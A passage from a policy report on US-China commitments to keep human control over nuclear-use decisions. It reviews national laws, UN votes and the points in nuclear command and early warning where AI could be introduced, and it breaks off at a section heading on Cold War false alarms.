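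Another difficulty is that nobody has defined "major", so it is unclear whether the word covers steps that make nuclear war more likely without starting one, such as raising the alert level, sending mobile missile launchers out of their bases or jamming an enemy's warning satellites. The Lima statement does not cover those steps. Bessent's broadest version, which refers to "any" military decision, might cover them and even software that assesses whether an attack is under way. If China accepted that reading, Shenzhen would extend human participation to early warning, which Lima does not cover. There is no evidence that China has accepted it, or that the American government means it.

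The Shenzhen commitment is also less well documented than the Lima one. Both governments published the same words for Lima, but the public record of Shenzhen is a single account of a private conversation, given by the Treasury secretary, whose department has no responsibility for nuclear forces. If either government later denied or reinterpreted the Shenzhen understanding, the other could not point to agreed wording.

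For nuclear weapons, the Lima statement is still the stricter and better documented commitment. The Shenzhen understanding does not conflict with it, since a human who controls a decision is also involved in it. But officials may come to treat the newer, vaguer wording as a replacement, which would weaken the standard for nuclear use from human control to human involvement without either government announcing a change.

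### The November dialogue and the Miami summit

The AI exchange planned for November may not have taken place as a separate meeting. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for it, according to EconoTimes, and no report of a session had come to light by December 5. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, which fits that explanation. If so, experts had not yet begun detailed work on testing models or on rules for the incident channel.

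Another limitation is who runs the dialogue. The publicly known discussions have run through Bessent and He, who also handle tariffs and investment. They can raise the subject with both presidents, which seems to have mattered in 2024. But there is no public evidence that defense officials have joined the AI talks, just as neither government listed a defense ministry in its Geneva delegation. A firmer commitment on nuclear command would need people who know how the warning and launch systems work and have permission to discuss them.

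Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year in mid-December, at the G20 summit that Trump is hosting in Miami. Their unfinished business is mostly economic. They still have to agree on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods on each side and decide the future of the trade truce, which expires in January 2027. Neither government is known to have put nuclear weapons or the Shenzhen understanding on the agenda.

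In Shenzhen the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan would be a natural place to restate the Lima sentence or to put Bessent's account into agreed wording. The Chinese readout gives no deadline for the plan and does not indicate whether it will cover AI.

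## Have national rules or other governments made the pledge firmer?

National rules and other governments have made the pledge only slightly firmer. Supporters of human control have looked for something more durable than a leaders' statement, either in national law or from more governments. US law has one relevant clause, and no comparable Chinese rule is publicly known. Britain and France promise more than Biden and Xi did in Lima, and the UN General Assembly has asked for even more, but neither those promises nor the UN request is legally binding.

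### American policy

American policy is older and broader than the Lima statement. New administrations usually produce a statement of nuclear policy, and under Biden the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some of the warning and assessment that comes before an order, which the Lima statement leaves out. But the Pentagon did not define "critical", so it can decide for itself whether, for example, software that filters radar signals is covered.

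In October 2024, about three weeks before Lima, the administration turned this policy into an instruction. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), issued alongside a national security memorandum that Biden signed, forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human in the loop from the same critical actions. According to Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the memorandum told a National Security Council committee to publish the framework, which sorts the AI uses it regulates into those that are prohibited, those that are "high impact" and those that affect federal personnel. The nuclear clause is in the prohibited category. It binds government agencies, but a president can withdraw it without asking Congress.

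It is unclear how far either document still applies under Trump. A posture review describes the policy of the administration that wrote it, and the next administration can ignore it. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and told officials to review the measures that had followed from it. These included the memorandum, so the review put the framework in doubt but did not cancel it.

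The policy has survived better than the documents. On October 31, 2025, France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, told a UN committee that the three countries "reiterate our long-standing commitment" to human control. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) applies the commitment to "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, nearly the wording of the 2022 review. Three days later the American delegation referred other governments to that joint statement, according to the UN transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Trump has not publicly repeated the Lima sentence with Xi, but his government has made a broader promise with two allies. The promise takes up one sentence of a long statement about other resolutions, which may be why it attracted so little notice.

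### The clause in American law

Congress put a related principle into the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, about five weeks after Lima. The clause, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, does not mention China or the Lima statement. It declares it to be American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and it names three places where that could happen:

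- the functioning of the weapons themselves;
- the checks that confirm an order really comes from the command authorities;
- the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear use.

"Positive" here means that a person must act before a weapon is used. A system that would launch unless somebody stopped it would violate the principle. But the clause covers only how a president's decision is carried out, not the information behind it, which makes it narrower in this respect than the 2022 review. An AI that wrongly reported an attack would not obviously breach the clause if people then carried out the president's order.

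The same section also encourages some uses of AI. In an opening passage that expresses only its opinion, Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of "critical strategic communications and early warning networks", plan more efficiently and model how weapons work, though it says particular care is needed. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, interprets it as allowing AI in early warning while leaving final authorization to people. That is a fair reading, although the text mentions securing the warning networks, not letting AI interpret what they detect. On either reading, an American negotiator who proposed keeping AI out of early warning altogether would be going against the stated opinion of Congress.

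Section 1638 is harder to discard than the posture review or the framework, because only another act of Congress can repeal it. But it is still weak law, because it states its policy with the word "should", requires no report or certification, and sets no penalty. It is unclear who could sue over a breach, or how anyone outside the government would learn of one.

The next year's defense act, for fiscal 2026, does not appear to have gone further. The Institute for Law & AI's list of the act's notable AI provisions includes a steering committee on the future of AI, a system for assessing models, and a provision on waivers from the policy on autonomous weapons. None of the listed provisions is specifically about nuclear command, though a smaller clause elsewhere in the act could be.

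Congress did not pass a stricter proposal, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which Senator Edward Markey and three members of the House, including one Republican, introduced in April 2023. It would have barred the Defense Department from spending money on an autonomous system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to choose targets for one, without "meaningful human control". A spending ban would bind officials more tightly than section 1638 does, because federal employees break the law if they spend money in ways Congress has forbidden. Like section 1638, however, this ban would not cover warning or advice. Congress could also lift it in any later spending act.

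### What is public about China's rules

China has no publicly known law or military regulation specifically on AI in nuclear command. This is weak evidence that none exists, since its armed forces do not publish most of their internal rules. The closest public equivalent is the official description of a "highly centralized" command, which does not cover what software may do before an order to use nuclear weapons is given.

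China's public documents deal with military AI in general. In a 2021 position paper submitted to UN talks on conventional weapons, the government argued that humans should bear ultimate responsibility for AI weapons, but it set no rule for nuclear forces. Chinese diplomats have spoken in similarly general terms since. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence", according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

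The Lima statement is therefore China's most specific public commitment on human control of nuclear weapons use, while for the United States it repeats part of an existing, fuller policy. This gives Washington a reason to value the statement more than its content would suggest, because without it Washington would have almost nothing on nuclear use to hold Beijing to.

### The other three nuclear powers

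The wording that France read out in 2025 comes from a 2022 working paper by Britain, France and the United States on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict, which SIPRI quotes. Like the American posture review, the British and French statements are political commitments that leave "critical" undefined and that a new government could drop. The difference is that Britain and France have now repeated the same words for more than three years, through changes of government in both countries.

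Russia has made no comparable public commitment. Its delegate explained why in a UN debate on October 30, 2025, recorded in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Russia thinks it counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear forces from the wider question of strategic stability. Because the subject is so sensitive, Russia wants it discussed mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. It also considers commitments premature because governments have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any pledge made now would be open to conflicting interpretations.

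The last objection has some merit, because the Lima statement has this defect, but it is weaker than Russia suggests. Governments often adopt a principle first and argue about its exact scope later, and a promise that no machine will order a nuclear strike has a clear central meaning even if borderline cases are disputed. A government that preferred to keep its options open could also make the same argument indefinitely.

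### The UN resolution of 2025

Russia was speaking about a Mexican draft on AI in nuclear command, which the General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025. Its operative part, in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four paragraphs:

1. The Assembly "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI.
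2. It urges nuclear-armed states that have not done so to publish policies stating that these systems will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to inform other governments voluntarily about how they carry this out, as far as their security allows.
3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures.
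4. It puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

The first paragraph covers far more than the Lima statement because it applies to the systems as a whole, not just to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The second calls for a published national policy and some account of how it works, neither of which is in the Lima statement. The preamble also takes note of the Lima affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations", so a sentence that two presidents agreed on in private talks is now a reference point for the whole membership.

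The resolution uses the verb "demands" but creates no legal duty, because Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations. When introducing the draft, Mexico's delegate stressed that it would cost nothing and set up no new mechanism. Egypt voted for it but regretted that the sponsors had given up much of the text's ambition in search of agreement and that the nuclear powers had still not supported it. Switzerland also voted in favor, but thought the text did not address what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons or explain concretely what should happen next.

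The vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China is not on that list, and RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

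The United States, Britain and France said they opposed the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. Japan abstained for a similar reason, and Australia made the same complaint but voted in favor, so the point was not just a pretext. Still, it seems a weak reason to vote against a text whose main demand is close to what the three countries promise in the next sentence of their explanation. The American delegation may also have objected to the UN having any role. In the same session, it voted against a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024, and warned that the text could lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

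China's reason is harder to establish. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the delegations that explained their votes on the AI text, but it is unclear what explanation China gave. Its speech on a Japanese nuclear disarmament draft, the day before the committee voted, offers a clue. China objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and argued that countries with different arsenals and policies should decide voluntarily what to disclose. The second paragraph of the AI resolution calls for voluntary disclosure of this kind, and China could have accepted the principle of human control but disliked that request. This would also fit its conduct in 2024, when it accepted one narrow sentence in Lima after declining to endorse the longer Seoul document.

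The votes don't reliably show what each country is willing to promise. China came closer to supporting the resolution than the United States did, although American policy on human control is more detailed than China's.

| Country | Vote on the resolution | Public commitment on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The decision to use nuclear weapons, with China; all critical actions that inform or execute it, with Britain and France |
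| China | Abstained | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Britain | Against | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision |
| France | Against | All critical actions that inform or execute the decision |
| Russia | Against | None comparable known |

The Assembly was due to take up the subject again in autumn 2026, but no result of a new vote had been found by December 5.

### Two failures in 2026

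Governments had another chance in New York that spring, at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this treaty, the five countries in the table may keep nuclear weapons for now but must pursue disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire any. The members meet about every five years to review the treaty. They adopt conclusions by consensus, so a single objector can block any passage.

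Early drafts of the 2026 conclusions included language on AI in nuclear command and control. Only Russia opposed it, and it was gone by the final draft, according to InDepthNews (2026). It is unclear how strict the passage was. If the report is right, the episode is more encouraging than the UN vote. The United States and China did not oppose the language, even though the document would have needed their approval, which suggests that four of the five powers can accept some wording on AI and nuclear command.

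The conference failed for another reason. The main dispute was over a sentence declaring that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on a passage faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference president then asked for agreement at least on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document. It was the third in a row to fail, which had never happened before, according to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026).

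AI language in the final text would have been a political commitment, not a treaty amendment. But it would have put Russia on record for the first time, in front of nearly every country in the world.

The summit in Spain three months earlier had also shown how little the United States and China wanted from large meetings. It was the third in the series that had produced the Seoul document, and neither country joined its declaration. China had not endorsed the Seoul document either, but the United States had, one of three permanent members of the Security Council to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain* (2025). The declaration in Spain concerned military AI in general, so the American refusal does not mean that the Trump administration had changed its mind about nuclear weapons. The administration had restated the human-control commitment three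 months before the summit.

### Would a statement by all five powers help?

Section 1638 is the only statute among these texts, and it binds only the American government, and only loosely. The 2024 framework binds American agencies if it is still in force. The others are political. None of the texts gives China or the United States a legal claim against the other.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposes starting with the five powers and working toward a worldwide agreement. Its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, which draws on talks between 2022 and 2024 among experts from all five countries, suggests joint political declarations as a first step but acknowledges that they are not enough on their own.

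Such a declaration would matter mainly because it would add Russia and its arsenal to the Lima statement. If Sullivan is right that China worried about exposing a difference with Moscow, a joint text would also remove that worry. Adding Britain and France would matter much less, because they already promise more than the Lima statement contains.

The statement would probably be weakly worded, because Russia would have to agree to every word and has so far rejected each multilateral text on the subject for which its position is known. Russia might also insist on linking AI to wider disputes over strategic stability, as its delegate proposed at the UN, which could delay the statement for years. The precedent is also discouraging. In January 2022 the leaders of the five powers affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the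 three Western powers have since accused it of using "dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in support of the war.

A five-power statement would therefore be worth having if it repeated the Lima sentence without weakening it, but the United States and China should not wait for one before making progress themselves. Russia could adopt the same sentence on its own at any time, without negotiation, as the General Assembly has in effect invited it to do.

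More signatures would also leave the pledge as hard to verify as before. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that international limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems are unlikely because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. It argues that countries can do more by managing their own systems, for instance by preferring uses that leave time for human review. Lima is a partial counterexample, since the two governments agreed on a principle that neither could verify. But the argument is a good reason for stronger rules inside each country. Washington would learn more about how Beijing understands the pledge from a Chinese regulation matching section 1638, even a short one, than from a fifth signature on the same sentence.

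## Where could AI enter nuclear command, and where is it already?

AI could enter at every step from detecting an incoming missile to launching a response. The only step the Lima statement clearly covers is the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Software already does much of the work at the other steps, but the United States and China keep secret how much of that software is AI in the modern sense, meaning programs that learn patterns from data instead of following fixed rules.

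### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

A surprise attack by long-range missiles leaves the least time to respond. A missile fired from the other side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine closer to shore takes about 15. If the president wants to launch the silo-based missiles before they are hit, the warning, the decision and the order must all happen within that time.

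Neither government publishes a full timetable, so the one below combines estimates. The figures from the briefing onward are American and come mostly from Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The detection and alert times are Pentagon estimates for China's system, summarized by Erickson (2025). The American system may be faster. In a scenario from a popular book reviewed in New Politics, satellites detect a launch within three seconds and the president hears of it after three minutes. The scenario is dramatized, though its author interviewed about 50 former officials and experts.

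| Step | Approximate time | Does the Lima statement apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor detection | Within 90 seconds of launch | No |
| Data fusion and first alert | Within 3–4 minutes | No |
| Attack assessment | No separate public figure; continues during the conference | No |
| Conference with the leader | Briefing as short as 30 seconds | No |
| Choice of option | From 2–3 minutes to just under 10 | Yes |
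| Authentication of the order | A few seconds | Indirectly |
| Transmission | A couple of minutes | Indirectly |
| Launch from silos | A little over a minute | Unclear |

Estimates of how long the president would have differ partly because they measure different things. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow less than 10 minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide. Blair gives six minutes or less to "deliberate and decide" in some high-threat situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. A submarine attack would leave even less time. If the alert takes three minutes and the order and launch take five, about seven minutes remain for everything else, including the decision.

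This is the worst case, and some analysts think it gets too much attention. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that a president can always wait. They think the pressure to fire the silo missiles would be high only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy them, and they consider such an attack extremely unlikely. They also note that the United States has long had a policy of not relying on launch on warning. Blair replies, in effect, that practice differs from policy. He describes exercises that still rehearse "jamming" the president, or pressing for an order before the first warhead lands. Both accounts can be true, since a president who is free to wait may still face officers who expect an immediate reply and checklists designed around one.

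In a slower crisis, leaders might have days or weeks to decide. AI would matter less for its speed than for its influence on what they believed about the enemy.

### From the sensors to the assessment

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, and radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Much of this detection is already automatic. The system generates an alert when a reading passes a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic path, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Machine-learning software could also detect faint or unfamiliar launches, but it could report a launch that had not happened or dismiss a real one unlike anything in its training data. Developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they would have to train the software on missile tests and simulations.

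Data fusion combines reports from different sensors into one picture. The American system for this has a safeguard called dual phenomenology, which requires confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). AI could combine many more sources, and faster. But if one model processed both the radar and the infrared data, a single flaw could produce matching errors in both, and the two confirmations operators saw would no longer be independent.

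New satellites make this problem more pressing. The Pentagon certifies its main early-warning satellites for nuclear use, but it is also adding larger numbers of uncertified sensors. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, asks how much weight commanders should give to this lower-quality data, and how they can guarantee safety if AI helps combine it. AI is an obvious tool for sorting so much data, but using it that way would also leave part of the judgment about which sensors to trust to software.

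The next stage is attack assessment. Computers calculate each missile's path, likely target and time of arrival, while human analysts consider whether the warning makes sense given the international situation. AI could help tell warheads from decoys or infer what the attacker is trying to destroy. But software could misjudge a real attack, mistaking a limited strike for the start of an all-out one, which would call for a very different reply. Chambers and colleagues consider this kind of misunderstanding during a war a greater danger than a massive launch on a false alarm. They note that operators correctly identified every past false warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision.

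The Lima statement applies to none of this work, though the broader American promise probably covers at least the assessment.

### From the conference to the launch

If the warning looks serious, staff connect the president by secure line with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Blair writes that in drills and in real incidents involving North Korean and other missiles, key advisers often were not told in time, and sometimes none joined the call. AI could keep a shared summary up to date for whoever did join. The most likely error is leaving out doubt, so that a probable launch appears in the summary as a certain one. After a 30-second briefing, nobody would have time to check the original data.

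Hays sees a possible benefit at this point, because better warning data could settle sooner whether an attack is real and leave time for a longer conference with more people. That is a good argument for AI in early warning, but it assumes that commanders would give the minutes saved to the president rather than use them to launch sooner.

The president then chooses from prepared war plans, which a military aide carries along with a one-page summary of the main options. If there is time, Strategic Command can prepare a different plan. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools that continuously generate and re-rank strike options as new intelligence arrives. Such a tool might underestimate civilian deaths, misjudge how the enemy would respond, or omit the option of waiting. The Lima statement does apply here, but a president could satisfy it by picking the top option on the software's list.

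To authenticate the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The check takes seconds, so AI can add little, although it might help expose an impostor. The check could fail by accepting a forged order or rejecting a genuine one. A convincing fake voice could confuse the conference but would not supply the code. The Lima statement applies indirectly at this step, because if the system accepted a forgery, no authorized person would have made the decision.

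The Pentagon's war room then sends the order straight to the launch crews. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the chosen plan, the starting time, a code to unlock the weapons and another to prove that the order is genuine. Software already composes the message once a human has decided, according to Saltini and colleagues. AI could route the message around jamming or damage. AI could also help defend the network against intruders, as an official of the Space Force's acquisition command suggested in The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*. An ordinary failure would delay or lose the message. The worst failure would be a valid message sent without a human decision, which would plainly violate the Lima statement.

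At the missile bases, crews check the codes against those in their safes, and two people must act together. As many as 400 silo missiles could launch within five minutes of the president's order, and submarines could fire about 15 minutes after it. Nobody can recall or disable a silo missile after launch. A machine could do the crews' work faster, but it might carry out an order that a person would have questioned. It is unclear whether replacing the crews would breach the Lima statement, since a human would still have decided to use the weapons. Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act is stricter because it calls for "positive human actions" in carrying out the decision.

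### What the United States is known to use

The American NC3 network consists of perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of them designed during the Cold War. Parts of it ran on floppy disks until 2019, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The government is now replacing much of the network, and this is the main opportunity to add AI. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on running and modernizing it from 2025 through 2034.

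The nuclear command network is already partly automatic. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the early-warning systems as "semi-automated". Software raises alerts, composes messages, tracks the readiness of the nuclear forces and presents options to commanders. Some writers count all of this as AI. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) treats automation and AI together as having been integral to nuclear operations for decades. Under this broad definition, "AI is already in nuclear command" is true but not very informative. Software that follows fixed rules can fail too, but engineers can usually read the rules and test them against the specification. That is much harder with a model that has learned its behavior from data.

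The best official evidence on newer AI comes from Strategic Command. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, promoted AI as a way to make better and faster decisions while calling for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). In his written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays quotes, Cotton committed the command to using AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and added that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He also repeated in full the 2022 posture review's promise to keep a human in the loop.

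Cotton's statement also indicates that wide adoption of AI was probably still a plan as of early 2025. He wrote that the command needed data scientists, and that new engineering methods offered a chance to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture. He would be unlikely to describe it that way if machine learning were already in use throughout the network.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept the same policy. He wants AI to spot early signs of change for intelligence analysts and to provide decision-support tools and wargames for senior leaders, but not to replace humans in key decisions, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He conceded that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in integrating new technology. Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* reports that he also warned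 in August 2026 that adversaries could use advanced AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks". Expecting to have less time gives commanders a stronger reason to want AI themselves.

Pressure to adopt AI also comes from the rest of the Pentagon. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 tells the armed forces to become "AI-first" and to field new commercial models soon after their public release. Its main projects include AI agents for battle management and decision support. The strategy is not known to contain separate rules for nuclear command, and its pace is hard to reconcile with the slow certification that nuclear systems require. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a department rapidly scaling up AI for its forces, helped by GenAI.mil, its internal platform for generative AI. The people who prepare nuclear plans and briefings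 therefore increasingly work in offices that have such tools, though none of this shows that the tools have reached the nuclear network.

No publicly known American policy specifically permits or bars language models in nuclear command. The known work with these models is at the nuclear weapons laboratories. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to let cleared researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia use its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since April 2024 to evaluate its models' nuclear abilities and risks. Saltini and colleagues argue that these projects and Cotton's remarks make it "highly likely" that advanced AI is being integrated into NC3. The laboratory projects are weak evidence for that, because the laboratories design and maintain warheads and study nuclear risks but do not warn the president of attacks or transmit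 launch orders.

On the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, the White House's senior director for arms control under Biden, discussed where AI could enter nuclear command and early warning and where it is "starting to creep" in. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* predicts that the first uses will be in warning sensors and decision support. The public record is consistent with some machine learning in peripheral parts of the command network, mainly for analysis, and shows no AI system that chooses or orders a strike.

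### What is known about China

Most of the detailed information about China's warning system comes from the Pentagon, which has an interest in describing the threat but also has intelligence that outsiders lack. The Pentagon released its latest annual report on the Chinese armed forces on December 23, 2025 (Erickson, *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, 2025). In it, the Pentagon judges that China "probably made progress" in 2024 toward an early warning counterstrike, the Chinese version of launch on warning (quoted in California Insider, *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). It expects China to keep refining and practicing this ability for the rest of the decade.

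The report's evidence concerns each part of the chain:

- **Satellites.** China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. They sit in geosynchronous orbit, high enough to watch the same part of the Earth continuously.
- **Radars.** Large ground-based radars can probably detect missiles thousands of kilometers away, which would give China a second source to check against its satellites.
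- **Missiles.** China has likely loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly because they need no fueling, according to Breaking Defense (2025).
- **Practice.** In December 2024, Chinese forces fired several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training center, as an early warning counterstrike would require. The Heritage Foundation cites this test from the report.

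These findings suggest that China is building the option to launch on warning, not that it has decided to use it routinely. A loaded silo contains a missile but not necessarily a warhead. The 90-second detection time is also less certain than it looks, since summaries of the report qualify it with "reportedly".

Chinese official statements are much more general. China's 2015 defense white paper promised to improve "strategic early warning" and "rapid reaction", but did not say that the country would launch before an attack landed. A 2013 textbook from the armed forces' Academy of Military Science did describe launching after confirming an enemy nuclear launch but before the warheads arrived, and treated this as compatible with no first use. The textbook shows that officers were studying this option, but doesn't establish that Xi has approved it.

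Chinese military writing on AI is plentiful but rarely deals openly with nuclear command. Its main concept is "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, planning and command. The 2019 defense white paper described this kind of war as "on the horizon". Writers who favor it expect AI to help commanders understand a battle and compare plans faster than the enemy can. Others doubt that the software is reliable enough, partly because Chinese forces have little recent combat experience to train it on. Nearly all of this discussion concerns conventional war. No known official Chinese text describes AI in nuclear warning or launch.

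Outsiders can only infer whether China uses AI in its nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues point out that China has a simpler network than the United States and no Cold War hardware to adapt, so it could install modern technology faster. That is plausible, and a warning system built in the 2020s may well use machine learning to process its signals. A short warning time would also give China the same reasons to automate that American officers cite. But China's leaders keep nuclear command "highly centralized" and may be reluctant to trust software that their own officers cannot explain. It is unclear from the available evidence which consideration has prevailed.

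### How AI can arrive through shared systems

AI could influence a nuclear decision even if neither government installed it in a nuclear system. Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. Some of the radars that warn of a nuclear attack are also used for missile defense. Hays notes that a group of hardened satellites certified to carry nuclear orders has mostly carried conventional communications. The Pentagon also wants to use commercial systems in the future network.

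Suppose a conventional command uses AI to search satellite images for missile launchers. The program flags that an enemy's mobile missiles have left their bases, and its report goes into a shared database or cloud system. An analyst preparing the president's briefing finds the report there and adds it to the evidence that an attack is coming. The program's developers never intended it for nuclear use, and nobody certified it for that. By the time the report reaches the president, it may look like any other piece of intelligence.

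China has similar overlaps. Its Rocket Force operates both nuclear and conventional missiles, including the DF-26, which can carry either type of warhead. The Pentagon's December 2024 report, as described by SpaceNews, found that China was increasingly using satellites and AI to support military operations, including by tracking American and allied forces. The same tracking could help China judge whether American nuclear forces were preparing to strike.

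Entanglement also makes errors more dangerous for the other side. If American AI tools recommended jamming a satellite to blind Chinese conventional forces, and the satellite also supported nuclear warning, Beijing could mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack. This could happen even if neither country used AI to control nuclear weapons.

Strategic Command regards closer integration as an advantage. In the same October 2024 remarks, Cotton said that superior AI allows "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities" and so strengthens deterrence. Shared systems can be cheaper, and a larger network can be harder to destroy. But a promise to keep AI out of nuclear systems means less as conventional and nuclear forces share more of their systems. The Lima statement avoids this problem only because it makes no such promise.

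### Perimeter and launch without AI

A machine does not need modern AI to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union showed this in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system often called the "Dead Hand" and designed to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. Russia is believed to have kept it.

Published accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system rest largely on the testimony of former Soviet officers and differ in detail, but they broadly agree on how it worked. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, radiation and ground shocks. If the sensors detected these signs and contact with the high command was lost, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Those officers could fire rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch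 orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

Every part of this system was possible with 1980s sensors, radios and simple logic. According to most accounts, the officers make the final decision, and Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version but rejected it. That version would have required no great technical advance. The Lima statement's sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, so a fully automatic system of this kind would violate it as clearly as one run by a language model, whereas an agreement that banned only AI might not cover it.

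A serious argument for such systems is that leaders who are sure their forces will retaliate even after they are dead have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Perimeter may therefore have given Soviet leaders more time to think. But it also created a danger that its sensors would be wrong when nobody in authority was left to correct them.

In 2019 Curtis McGiffin and Adam Lowther, two Americans who worked in military education and research, proposed a US "dead hand" that would use AI, because they feared that presidents would have too little time to decide. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* agrees with them about the problem but opposes their solution. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, listed automated retaliation among the possible uses of AI in nuclear command. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argued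 in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automatic threat might be harder to dismiss as a bluff because the leader could not back down once it was in place, but this also means that no one could stop a launch after a false alarm. There is no public sign that the United States or China has adopted such a system.

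## Does a human decision protect against faulty warnings and advice?

A human decision protects against a faulty warning only if the person has other information to check it against, and time to check. The Lima statement calls for a human decision but doesn't guarantee that information or time, and it relies on the person to notice the machine's errors. The best-known false alarms of the Cold War partly support that reliance, because people did catch the errors. But in the two American cases they used information that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and careless use of AI could remove that information.

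### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

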